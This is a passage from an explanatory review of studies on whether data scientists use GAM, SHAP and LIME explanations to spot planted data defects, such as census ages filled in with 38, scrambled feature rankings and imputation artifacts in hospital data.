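To create the missing-value defect, Kaur and colleagues took 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 and replaced their ages with 38, the average age in the table. This imitates the common shortcut of filling gaps in a column with the column's average.

The alteration affected a small part of the table. *The Adult dataset*, the University of Toronto's notes on the same data, reports that 23.93% of people earned more than $50,000. That is about 11,700 people in the full table, so the researchers would have changed about 1,170 rows, or 2.4% of the total.

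But all those rows now have the same age and the same outcome. Suppose that 1,200 people in the original table are 38 and that 360 of them (30%) earn more than $50,000. Changing the ages of about 1,130 other high earners to 38 brings the group to 2,330 people, of whom 1,490 (64%) earn more than $50,000. The share falls slightly at 37 and 39, because those ages have lost a tenth of their high earners.

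The GAM can reproduce this jump because its lookup table for age holds one score for each bin, or range of ages (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023, *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*). If 38 has its own bin, its score can rise without changing the scores for 37 and 39, and the plot then has a narrow spike at 38. In this example, the rise from 30% to 64% is an increase of about 1.4 in the log-odds, although the spike's actual height also depends on what the model learns from the other columns. Older GAMs often used smooth curves, which would have turned the spike into a gentler bump. LightGBM can also isolate 38, by splitting the data just below and just above it.

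As with the blank incomes in the loan example, an accuracy test would not expose the problem if the test rows contain the same altered ages.

The planted defect is easier to notice than the usual effect of filling in missing values with an average. If Kaur and colleagues had replaced the ages of 10% of everyone, regardless of income, the share of high earners at 38 would have moved from 30% to about 25%, close to the figure for the whole table. The plot would have shown only a small dip that is easy to overlook. The large spike appeared because only high earners lost their ages. It gave participants who noticed it a clue that the missing ages were related to income, which is when filling them in with an average does the most harm.

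Chen, Tan and colleagues argue that problems with missing values can be hard to see in raw data and may be easier to see after training a readable model. They also describe coding a missing value as an impossible number, such as −1. In the census table, this would have put people with missing ages in their own bin, and its high score would have been hard to mistake for an effect of being 38.

### What the participants noticed

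| Problem | What was in the notebook | What the question asked | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | How age relates to income | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | How type of employer relates to income | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | How each column relates to income | 3 of 11 |
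| Arbitrary bins | Weekly hours cut into four ranges | How hours relate to income | 3 of 11 |
| Change over time | Data from 1994 | Whether the model would work on current data, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug from | Explanations of 20 wrong predictions | How to improve the model's accuracy | 8 of 11 |

The last two rows are not about defects in the data. Almost everyone doubted that a model from 1994 would still work, but they could get that doubt from the question itself, without looking at a plot. Eight people recognised that 20 mistakes were too few to guide improvements. If the researchers used the standard test set of 16,281 rows, the GAM made about 1,500 mistakes, so 20 of them could easily be unrepresentative.

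Participants noticed these two problems in 18 of 22 chances, but noticed the four problems in the data in only 11 of 44. Even that count is generous, since each question pointed to the affected column and any sign of confusion or suspicion earned credit.

One of the four defects was not strictly planted, because the original table already had one column naming each person's education level and another giving the same level as a number. A later paper, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), describes this redundancy as already present in the data. Excluding this defect hardly changes the result, since participants noticed the other three in 8 of 33 chances.

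Some of the defects are easier to see in a plot than others. The filled-in ages cause a one-year jump in the age curve, which anyone who knows roughly how income changes with age has reason to question. The duplicate categories leave no odd shape. The researchers replaced the original table's single category for federal employees with "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." Each gets its own bar, so a reader has to notice that the labels mean the same thing, which only one person did.

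Redundant columns are even harder to spot in a single plot because they split an effect between them. Suppose a degree raises the log-odds of a high income by 1.0. If two columns both record education, each might show a rise of 0.5, and a feature with an effect of 0.7 would rank above both. Each plot would look reasonable, but education would seem less important than it is. To find the problem, a participant had to compare the two columns and add their effects.

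The bins for weekly working hours were 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90. Someone who works 35 hours falls in the same bin as someone who works 55, so the model has to treat the two alike. The plot shows four levels, one for each bin. It explains the model faithfully but can't show differences that the data preparation removed, so a participant could only object to the choice of ranges.

Kaur and colleagues report that participants identified 2.5 of the six issues on average. The counts in the table add up to 29, or 2.6 per person, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the findings. More importantly, the paper doesn't include a count of suspicions about columns with nothing wrong with them, so someone who distrusted every plot would have received full marks.

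Participants were fairly confident. On average, they rated their understanding of the plots 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations 5.0. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 mistakes. It stayed at 5 or above for all four problems in the data, even though most people missed each one.

These ratings do not measure confidence that the data were sound, since a person can understand that the curve peaks at 38 without asking why. The second rating is more informative, because people who had just looked at a defective column generally considered its explanation reasonable.

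### Explaining the spike away

P9, a participant with a GAM, correctly read from the age plot that age 38 had the largest positive effect on income, and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The scoring rule could count "Not sure why" as confusion, but Kaur and colleagues do not state whether P9 received credit for it. P9 treated the plot as a reason to believe that 38-year-olds earn more, but it was evidence only that the model had learned this from the table.

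P8, who had SHAP, was more careful and ran several tests on the data. After comparing averages, P8 concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" P8 gave the maximum confidence rating of 7. But the test and the model used the same altered table, so their agreement could show only that the model had learned the pattern in the data. Counting the people of each age would have been a better check. In the example above, the table would have about twice as many people aged 38 as aged 37, which is unlikely in a real population.

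Both participants reached the wrong conclusion because they checked the model against the data. This check looks sensible, and it can catch a model that misrepresents its data, but it can't catch errors in the data itself. In the pneumonia case, it would have confirmed the asthma rule.

Kaur and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance "misuse", a term from research on how people use automated systems. They found it in most participants and attribute part of it to the tools' reputation. P8 reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". P6 said they did not fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed that such a popular package showed them for a reason. P9 had never seen a model displayed this way and trusted the tool more because it seemed so transparent.

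Most participants were also puzzled by the numbers on the plots, whose meaning was explained only in the tutorial. Many overlooked that the axis ranges differed between plots and misjudged how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Participants kept using the plots despite these problems.

Two participants, by contrast, largely gave up on the tools, which the researchers call disuse. P7 complained that the GAM display was a visualization with no interpretation provided, "not an explanation system". P4 became sceptical of SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its values, and wanted to go back and check every earlier answer. P4 had also noticed the mismatched axes, and asked whether readers were supposed to measure one plot's bars with calipers.

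P4's reaction is hard to call a mistake. SHAP values depend on choices the plot doesn't show, such as the background data, and someone who doesn't know how the software produced a number has good reason not to rely on it. P7's complaint is about what the plot leaves to the reader. A GAM plot shows how the model uses age, but the reader has to know that nothing special happens to people's incomes at 38.

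Participants' trust in the tools hardly changed during the session. Their average score on a standard questionnaire was 3.70 before the ten questions and 3.90 afterwards, and with eleven participants the difference may be due to chance.

### The missing comparison with no tool

Eleven people are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. With four detections out of eleven, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 65%. The participants all came from one company and had a single session with unfamiliar data. A team that had worked with a dataset for months might know its columns better, and would have more time to investigate an odd curve. The study is more useful for showing in detail how people reason. Kaur and colleagues then tested the main findings in a survey of 197 data scientists.

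The study also doesn't show which tool works better. The published counts combine the six people who used the GAM with the five who used SHAP, and the tools explained different models. The researchers would have preferred to apply SHAP to the GAM, but the calculation was too slow. They chose LightGBM instead because the SHAP package has a fast method for it and because, like InterpretML's GAM, it uses boosted trees. The two models had similar accuracy but may have learned different patterns, so a difference between the groups could have come from the model, the display or the people in each group.

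The study's largest gap is that every participant had a tool. Giving a few participants only the table and the model's predictions could have shown whether the plots helped people find the filled-in ages, made no difference or distracted them. Participants could also inspect the data directly in the notebook, so even those who found a defect may have done so without help from the plots.

Four years later, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues ran an experiment that included a comparison group, with 119 people who had machine-learning experience. They used the same census data with the same ages changed to 38. One group of 25 had a boosted-tree model without a built-in explanation tool. Others had plots from a GAM or from SHAP, and two more groups had interactive dashboards. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

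| Group | Participants | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 25 | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| GAM plots | 24 | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

Scores with the dashboards were no better, at 41% and 42%. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues conclude that ready-made plots encourage people to settle for an answer that seems good enough. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. But people with the tools were not guessing at random, since they seldom chose the plainly wrong option and often chose one that looked right at a glance.

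To stop people dropping out, the researchers gave the "no explanation tool" group code for ranking the features and for calculating, but not drawing, each feature's effect. This group also used about three hints per person, compared with about one and a half in the groups with plots, and one hint contained a plot of the kind the other groups saw from the start. The group's advantage may therefore come from the extra help and from having to write code and read documentation, as well as from not having ready-made plots.

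The experiment also differed from the 2020 study by testing whether people could interpret the data and the model, for example by asking them to choose the age range most likely to have a high income. Participants did rate how likely the data was to contain errors with missing values or redundant features, and those who suspected more errors tended to answer more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.30). But the questions named the type of error, so the ratings don't show whether participants could have found the errors without that prompt. Neither study measured how many data scientists would have found the surplus of 38-year-olds with only the table and a simple chart of ages.

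## A survey of 197 data scientists shown genuine and scrambled explanations

The notebook sessions showed how eleven people misread a plot, but not how common such misreadings are or whether they depend on the tool. To find out, Kaur and colleagues ran an online experiment with 197 data scientists, which they report in the second half of the 2020 paper. The experiment used the same altered census data, models and tools as the sessions. The researchers also added a new fault by giving about half of the respondents explanations with the feature names in the wrong places.

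### Four groups and a set of wrong labels

Each respondent saw one tool, with either genuine or scrambled explanations. The researchers assigned both at random.

| Tool | Genuine explanations | Scrambled explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GAM from InterpretML | 49 people | 51 people |
| SHAP applied to LightGBM | 51 people | 46 people |

The researchers scrambled explanations by rearranging the feature names so that the features that contributed least appeared to matter most, and vice versa. In the three-feature loan model, for example, the term for income differs from its average by a mean of 4 points across the four earlier applicants, compared with 3 for missed payments and 2 for loan length. A genuine ranking puts income first, while a scrambled one would put loan length first with a bar of 4 and income last with a bar of 2.

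The researchers scrambled the ranking of features and the breakdowns of single predictions. They don't mention changing the plots of individual features, so everyone probably saw a genuine plot for age, with its planted spike at 38. A scrambled ranking has no visible defect, so to object to it, a respondent had to know enough about incomes to find the order implausible.

Kaur and colleagues recruited people through mailing lists at a large technology company and on social media, and admitted those who rated their machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. They received 253 responses and discarded 56 (22%) that contained gibberish or the same text in every open field. The survey paid everyone a $20 gift card, which can attract people who only want the payment, and this filter would catch only the most obvious of them. Careless answers among the remaining 197 would blur the differences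 between groups and lower the number of suspicions reported. But these respondents took about 44 minutes on average, which suggests that most of them made an effort.

Respondents saw a description of the data, a tutorial on their tool and the output of commands that participants in the sessions had often run, since the survey could not include a working notebook. They then answered four blocks of questions about the ranking of features, the effect of age, one correct prediction and one wrong prediction. Each block had a multiple-choice question about the plot and an open question where respondents could raise suspicions. Respondents also rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they understood the plots, that the explanations were reasonable and that the model was reasonable. At the end, they described the axes of the plots, rated the model's readiness for deployment and filled in a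 standard questionnaire on mental load.

Before analysing the answers, Kaur and colleagues registered eight outcomes and five comparisons for each. Preregistration makes it harder to report only the comparisons that turned out well, which matters here because three of the researchers had helped develop InterpretML. One comparison set all genuine explanations against all scrambled ones. Two compared genuine with scrambled explanations within each tool, and two compared GAMs with SHAP, first for genuine explanations and then for scrambled ones.

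### GAM users read the plots more accurately

| Outcome | GAM compared with SHAP | Scrambled compared with genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four multiple-choice questions | Higher with GAMs | No significant difference |
| Confidence in understanding the plots | Higher with GAMs | No significant difference |
| Mental load | Lower with GAMs | No significant difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No significant difference | No significant difference |
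| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower with GAMs, but only for scrambled explanations | Lower with both tools |
| Readiness of the model for deployment | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Suspicion about the data or model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Suspicion about the tool | No significant difference | No significant difference |

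The researchers ran 40 tests, five comparisons for each of eight outcomes, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results, but they found ten. The results were also consistent, with the GAM groups doing better on the first three outcomes with both genuine and scrambled explanations, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

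The multiple-choice questions tested whether participants could read the charts. One asked for the third most important feature "according to the explanation system", so a participant shown a scrambled ranking could answer correctly by naming the feature beside the third bar. This is probably why scrambling made no difference to accuracy. The GAM's advantage on these questions shows that its plots are easier to read, but not that they help people find faults.

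Kaur and colleagues did not test why the GAM plots were easier. One possible reason is that the SHAP package's force plot packs all the contributions to a prediction into a single bar, while InterpretML gives each feature its own. A participant in the sessions had wanted calipers for the force plot. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six ways of displaying an explanation, mostly with people who were not machine learning experts. The average comprehension score was 38.7 with the force plot and 39.7 with SHAP's waterfall plot, which gives each feature its own bar. Displays that left readers to infer the size of each effect scored only about 23. The force plot may therefore explain little of the GAM's advantage.

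The difference may also come from how a single feature is plotted. A GAM's plot for age is one line, but SHAP's plot for a model with interactions, such as LightGBM, is a scatter of points. If so, part of the difference comes from the model itself and would remain in any faithful display of LightGBM.

The advantage did not clearly reappear in the 2024 experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues. The GAM and SHAP groups answered almost the same share of questions correctly and rated their mental effort at 3.3 and 3.5 out of 7, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were only half as large as in 2020, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The questions were also harder because they asked respondents to interpret the plots. There is therefore good evidence that GAM plots are easier to use for reading off values, but only weak evidence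 that they are easier to use for drawing conclusions.

### Less confidence in the model, but few suspicions

Respondents who saw scrambled explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable. For the overall comparison, Kaur and colleagues report F(1,101) = 25.05, where F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. With 197 people in four groups, the second number in the brackets would normally be 193, but 101 corresponds to only about 105 people. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The F value implies a substantial drop in confidence either way, about 0.7 standard deviations if the test included everyone and about 1 if it included 105 people.

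The mere presence of a chart therefore did not reassure people, although the notebook sessions might have suggested it would. The researchers had altered only the explanations, but according to the paper, participants lost confidence in the model, while their confidence that the explanations were reasonable did not change significantly. In the slides *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan, who co-wrote the study, instead summarises the result as a loss of confidence in the explanations.

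The respondents' mistake is understandable. If a ranking puts a trivial feature first, either the model is strange or the ranking is wrong, and a respondent who could not run code had no way to tell which. In practice, a data scientist who blames the model may retrain it when the real problem is a bug in the plotting code.

Among participants who saw scrambled explanations, GAM users had less confidence in the model than SHAP users. With genuine explanations, confidence did not differ significantly between the tools. Kaur and colleagues interpret this as greater scepticism among GAM users and count it in favour of GAMs. People who read a ranking more accurately may also notice more often that it is absurd. However, none of the five registered comparisons directly tests whether scrambling lowered confidence more with GAMs than with SHAP. The difference between tools can be significant in one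 condition and not in the other even when scrambling lowers confidence by similar amounts for both.

Few respondents in any group wrote that they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool. Two researchers checked the open answers for such remarks and agreed completely on the 12% of answers they used to check their coding. The number of suspicious respondents did not differ significantly between the groups, but with so few of them the test could detect only a large difference. For example, a difference between 2 of 50 people in one group and 9 of 50 in another would have just missed the 5% threshold. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the tool had no effect on how many respondents voiced suspicion.

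The survey format may also have kept the number down, because respondents who wondered about the spike at 38 could not count the people of that age in the table or look at their rows. On the other hand, the survey showed them the age plot and asked about it, so they didn't have to find the right plot among many. The filled-in ages were the only planted defect with its own block of questions.

### What the score axis means

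Every plot in both tools has a score axis, labelled "Score" for the GAM and "SHAP value" for SHAP. On a GAM's age curve, the score is in log-odds, so a score of 0.5 raises a 24% chance of a high income to about 34%.

Kaur and colleagues asked respondents to describe the axes in their own words. They counted a description as accurate if it explained what the values represented, and as partial if it was correct but incomplete. Many just repeated the axis title.

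| Plot | Accurate | Partial | Repeated the title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of one prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Effect of one feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
| Ranking of features | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

Participants who did not understand the axis often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the recorded outcomes. On the age curve, such a reader might think a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of a high income. The reader could still notice a spike at 38, since its shape is visible without the units, but would have trouble judging how much it affects anyone's prediction.

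These figures probably understate what people knew. The question came late in a long survey, and someone who typed only "SHAP value" might have said more if an interviewer had asked. The researchers found it hard to separate a general grasp of the plots from an understanding of the scores. The percentages also seem to exclude some respondents, because no whole number of people out of 197 rounds to 1.9%. Even so, about half of the answers for each plot showed no understanding of the axis, and lack of effort is unlikely to explain all of them.

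When describing how they would use the plots at work, some respondents listed realistic uses, such as finding a model's most important features. Others expected the tools to check automatically for social bias in the data or for unfair outcomes, which no such tool could do at the time. A team that expects this might skip a fairness check because it believes the software has already done one.

### Why most respondents would deploy the model

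Although the model's training data contained several planted defects, 67.5% of respondents, or about 133 people, considered it more ready for deployment than not. Another 14.2% were neutral, and 18.3% gave it a low rating.

Many of them relied on intuition. One respondent thought the performance figures looked good and, based on experience with such figures, would deploy the model and see whether it worked. The model had a test accuracy of about 90%, but that figure was unlikely to reveal the planted defects. Some of these respondents said they would persuade a customer by asking the customer to trust their judgement.

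Others trusted the plots and made up reasons for what they showed. A respondent with genuine SHAP plots explained a positive effect of being widowed by suggesting that widowed people inherit assets. Another, whose SHAP explanations were scrambled, described a person with a college education, a full-time job and a spouse, and concluded that the high-income prediction made sense. Almost any feature in the census table has some plausible link to income, so a reader can usually explain whichever feature ranks first. This makes scrambled labels hard to catch in familiar data. An absurd ranking might stand out more in a table where most columns are obviously unrelated to the outcome.

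The low ratings had several causes too. One GAM user noticed the effect of the filled-in ages and asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" This person was in a scrambled group, but the question was about the planted spike, not the wrong labels. A SHAP user objected that marital status was the strongest predictor, and asked whether a lender should approve married people and refuse single ones. That would be an unsafe use of a pattern that may well be true of the data. A third respondent wanted confidence intervals and an overall test score before deploying the model. All three were cautious, but only the first had spotted a planted defect, so the 18.3% cannot serve as a detection rate.

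Scrambling the explanations lowered confidence in the model but did not significantly lower the deployment ratings. A later analysis in the paper suggests why. Holding other answers constant, each point of lost confidence went with a deployment rating only 0.23 points lower on the seven-point scale. A comparison between groups of about 50 people could easily miss a difference that small. Scrambling may therefore have made respondents slightly more reluctant to deploy the model, but it clearly did not make most of them refuse.

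### Experience, accuracy and caution

Kaur and colleagues had not preregistered several of their analyses, including that one. They used regression to find out who read the plots well and who gave low deployment ratings. Regression estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay the same.

Respondents read the plots more accurately if machine learning was a larger part of their daily work and if they had used it for longer. Longer experience and higher accuracy both went with lower deployment ratings. The coefficient for experience was −0.02. If the unit is months, as seems likely, two more years of experience would go with a rating about half a point lower. The coefficient for accuracy was −0.01 per percentage point, so one more correct answer out of four would go with a rating about a quarter of a point lower. These estimates are rough because both coefficients are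 rounded to a single digit. Each extra point of confidence that the explanations were reasonable went with a rating 0.37 points higher. All the factors together accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that people who understand what a tool shows evaluate the model more carefully, while those who don't rely on confidence and the tool's reputation. This is plausible, but the link with experience is weaker than the paper implies. The paper describes experience and confidence in the explanations as strongly negatively correlated, but the correlation is −0.17, so either one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model is −0.27, or about 7%. Some respondents also didn't fit the pattern. One with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with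 four years of experience who saw scrambled GAM explanations found no red flags.

The 2024 experiment supports only part of this account. People who answered more questions correctly again gave the data and model lower ratings for real-world use (correlation −0.28), but experience did not predict who would settle for a merely plausible answer. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues later studied the role of expertise directly in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

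In 2020, people who were more confident in their understanding read the plots more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), but in 2024, people who were more confident in their answers were less accurate (a correlation of −0.25). The difference in the questions may explain the reversal, since people can probably tell more easily whether they have found the third bar in a ranking than whether they have interpreted a curve correctly. The 2024 figure also includes the group without an explanation tool, whose members were more accurate and less confident than the others, so some of the negative correlation may reflect differences between the groups.

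Kaufman and colleagues provide stronger evidence that understanding a faulty model makes people trust it less. Their 818 participants judged loan decisions by a LightGBM model trained on the census data, and most of them saw a version that favoured men. Those who understood the explanations better trusted the model less, largely because they were more likely to notice the bias. In separate experiments, making the explanations clearer made people more aware of the bias, and making the model fairer increased their trust. So the participants were responding to the bias, not just becoming warier as they understood more.

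Most people immediately recognise sex discrimination as a fault, but a spike at age 38 takes more thought. All respondents in the 2020 survey judged models trained on the defective census data. Because no group saw a model trained on clean data, it is impossible to tell whether the experienced respondents had noticed something wrong or would have rated any model poorly.

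## Whether a filled-in missing value can be seen in SHAP and GAM explanations

A person can miss a defect because the explanation contains no trace of it or because they overlook the trace. Kaur and colleagues found that four of eleven data scientists noticed the ages filled in with 38, but we can't tell from that count why the other seven missed them. The reason matters because training people to read a plot helps only if the plot shows the defect.

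Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, separate the two causes with a computer program. They train it on the explanations a participant would see, then measure how often it correctly distinguishes models trained on defective data from models trained on clean data. If it succeeds on models not used in its training, the explanations must contain usable information about the defect. The researchers call this a simulated evaluation, or SimEval, and intend it as an inexpensive way to choose explanations before a study with people.

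### Training a program to read explanations

The researchers used the same census data as Kaur and colleagues. They produced each example for the program in five steps:

1. Draw a random part of the census table.
2. With a probability of one half, replace the ages of some high earners with 38.
3. Train a new income model on the result.
4. Draw a number of rows and record each row's features, the model's prediction and the explanation of that prediction.
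5. Label the whole set "defective" or "clean".

Every example comes from a different model, so the program has to learn a sign of the defect that holds across models. The program, a neural network, converts each row into a list of numbers, adds the lists together and classifies the total. The researchers trained it on up to 1,000 examples and tested it on 250 new ones, where guessing would be right about half the time.

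For redundant features, the defective tables kept two education columns with the same information. In the clean tables, the researchers randomized one so that only the other was informative.

They compared SHAP values, the terms of a GAM, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one case) and predictions without explanation. As in the 2020 study, SHAP and the GAM explained different models.

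### What the program could detect

The table gives the program's accuracy on the missing-value defect. The columns show how many rows it saw from each model.

| Information | 1 row | 10 rows | 100 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| GAM | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% |

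With SHAP or a GAM, 100 rows were enough for almost perfect accuracy. A small sample is less useful because the spike appears only in rows where the age is 38. LIME probably does badly because a straight line fitted to a neighbourhood of cases smooths over a spike one year wide.

These results seem to come from a stronger defect than the one Kaur and colleagues described. They reported changing the ages of 10% of high earners, but Chen, Johnson and colleagues found that changing 30% gave plots much closer to the published ones. In the earlier example with 1,200 people aged 38, changing 30% raises the share of high earners at that age to 82%, compared with 64% when 10% are changed.

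At 10%, with 1,000 rows, the program's average accuracy was only 82.3% with SHAP and 75.2% with the GAM. The SHAP results had a spread of 28 points over three runs, which is possible only if two runs came close to 100% and one close to 50%, so the program either learned to recognise the weaker defect or failed completely.

A low score may mean that the explanation has no trace of the defect, or only that this program did not learn to find it. When the researchers joined the rows end to end instead of adding them up, accuracy with 100 rows of SHAP values fell from 99.8% to 57.9%, but it recovered to 99.5% with 4.5 times as many training examples.

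The program given predictions but no explanations probably also missed evidence of the defect in the data. By the paper's definition of an example, it received the rows as well as the predictions. In the 30% version of the example above, 1,000 rows would include about 94 people aged 38, compared with about 25 in a clean table. Counting ages would have separated the two almost perfectly, yet the program reached only 67.3%. SHAP and the GAM made the defect easier to find.

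The results for redundant features are less clear. With SHAP, accuracy rose from 74.7% when the two columns matched in 10% of rows to 99.7% when they matched in 90%. With the GAM, it rose from 56.5% to 84.0% at a 50% match, then fell to 71.9% at 90%. The last two GAM figures have spreads of about 25 points, so the drop may again reflect failed runs. With LIME or predictions alone, accuracy stayed below 60%. The comparison is also artificial, because a program can pass this test by detecting that a randomized column has no effect on the predictions. The researchers did not include this defect in their test with people.

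### Filled-in values that leave no spike

Whether a filled-in value is visible depends on the type of GAM. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared several types on intensive-care records in which missing values of the P/F ratio, a blood-oxygen measure, had been replaced with the average. GAMs built from trees, including the EBM, showed a sudden dip in risk at that average. The dip did not appear in a GAM made of smooth curves or in one that tends toward flat curves.

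Chen, Tan and colleagues attribute the dip to missing values that were filled in with the average, 323.6. Doctors had not measured the ratio in 60% of patients, mostly because those patients seemed to have healthy lungs. The filled-in value grouped these patients with others whose measured ratio was about 323 and who were in more danger, so the model gave both groups a low risk.

More sophisticated ways of filling gaps can do more harm and be harder to spot. Chen, Tan and colleagues also estimated each missing ratio from the patient's other measurements. The estimates were too low for healthy patients and scattered across a wide range, so they lowered the predicted risk of many sick patients without producing a single obvious dip. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) reports that all the standard filling methods it tested also systematically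 biased SHAP values, with squared errors up to 3.1 times those of methods that leave the gaps unfilled.

Where a spike does exist, software can look for it. Chen, Tan and colleagues measured how sharply a GAM's curve bends at each bin. If the bins are equally wide, the measure is proportional to

fₖ₊₁ − 2fₖ + fₖ₋₁

where fₖ is the score of bin k. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give 0, while a spike of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.1 gives −2.8. Their program picks out the most extreme 5% or so of bins and raises an alarm if one of them contains the feature's average. It flagged four of the 13 continuous features in the intensive-care data. One was heart rate, where the spike was so small that the researchers had not noticed it by eye.

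### Eighty people learn to recognise a faulty model

Chen, Johnson and colleagues then tested people on the missing-value defect. They recruited 80 adults in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 20 to each kind of information. The workers did not need data science experience and earned $2.50 for a task that took about 21 minutes.

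Each question showed plots from a different "AI system" that predicted income. The plots covered eleven features, including age, and combined the explanations for 1,000 rows. Participants had to decide whether the system had a "bug". The instructions did not describe the defect or name the feature it affected. Participants practised on 15 systems, seeing the correct answers after every five, then judged 15 more without feedback.

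| Information | Accuracy in practice | Accuracy in the test, with 95% interval | Standard deviation between people in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 60.7% | 67.4% ± 11.5 | 27.1 points |
| GAM | 58.1% | 64.4% ± 7.2 | 15.6 points |
| LIME | 53.3% | 48.0% ± 5.4 | 12.3 points |
| Predictions only | 46.7% | 40.7% ± 5.2 | 11.9 points |

(The paper labels the last column as standard errors, but the numbers fit its intervals only as standard deviations.)

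People shown SHAP or GAM plots did about equally well, and significantly better than people shown LIME plots or only predictions. The evidence is stronger for the difference from predictions alone (p = 0.001) than from LIME (p of about 0.04). Part of the gap with the predictions-only group arises because that group did worse than guessing, which the paper does not explain. The SHAP group scored about 17 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the GAM group about 14 points above.

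The program scored 100% when given the same amount of SHAP or GAM information, so when people in these groups answered wrongly, they had usually overlooked a visible sign. The spread of scores also suggests this. Guessing on 15 questions produces scores with a standard deviation of 13 points, about the same as in the LIME and predictions groups. The standard deviation in the SHAP group was twice as large, probably because some people had learned to recognise the spike and others had not.

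The workers had several advantages that may help explain why their 67% accuracy looks much better than the data scientists' four out of eleven. They knew that some systems were faulty, practised on a single kind of defect and received feedback. They could succeed by learning that a cluster of dots sticking out at one age meant "bug", without understanding how it got there. The data scientists had to become suspicious of a plot on their own, although the question directed them to the age column. The spike in the workers' plots may also have been larger.

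People can also answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing. If they recognise the right answer for a share k of the systems and guess on the rest, their expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 67.4% then implies a k of about 35%, and the GAM group's 64.4% implies about 29%. These shares are close to four out of eleven (36%), though partly by coincidence, because the two studies measured different things. Still, a short training session clearly did not make most people reliable.

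### How well the program stands in for people

In another of the paper's tasks, participants saw a furniture item's price and had to say whether making the item longer would raise it. Although LIME was useless for finding a filled-in value, it was the best explanation for this task, both for the program (99.7% accuracy) and for people (69.4%). People with SHAP or a GAM did no better than guessing. LIME estimates how the prediction changes near one case, which is what participants had to judge. A SHAP value compares the case with an average, so a long item can have a positive value for length even where extra length would lower the price. In pilot studies, when the instructions described a positive score as contributing to a high price, many participants wrongly took it to mean that extra length would raise the price.

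*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to real fraud reviews of online payments. None of three explanation methods, including SHAP, significantly improved the program's decisions, a result that agreed with an earlier study of professional analysts. But the program predicted analysts' decisions on individual payments no better than the fraud model's own score did. The program can indicate whether an explanation contains useful information, but it does not imitate a person's judgement.

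Researchers now also use language models to simulate the reader of an explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict another model's answers to text questions. Explanations helped both, but how much they helped depended on how the questions were constructed and how capable the simulated reader was. A weak reader can therefore make an explanation look less informative than it is, as the failed runs on the census data suggest.

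### A fault planted in a hospital's incoming data

SHAP can also reveal faults that appear after training. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the first year of a hospital's records to predict how long procedures would take, then ran it on the next three years to simulate deployment. Partway through those three years, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13.

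They applied SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction, so each feature received a share of the error. Suppose the model predicts 100 minutes for a reference procedure and 130 for the same procedure in room 6. If the procedure actually takes 130 minutes, knowing the room reduces the error from 30 minutes to 0, so the room's share is −30. After the swap, a 100-minute procedure in room 13 is labeled "room 6". The model predicts 130 minutes, which raises the error from 0 to 30, so the room's share is +30.

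The model's overall error over time did not reveal the swap, but a plot of room 6's share of that error showed when it began. The same kind of plot also revealed a real fault that had left a field blank in some records, and a feature that gradually became less useful as medical practice changed.

Lundberg and colleagues did not test whether anyone would notice these plots unprompted. They knew which room to look at, whereas hospital staff would have to monitor every feature or set up automatic alarms. The method also requires the true outcome of each case, and it works only if the data change after training. If the census table's high earners had their ages replaced with 38 both before and after training, age would keep reducing the model's error, and its plot over time would look normal.

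## Apartment prices: visible coefficients and the model's large mistakes

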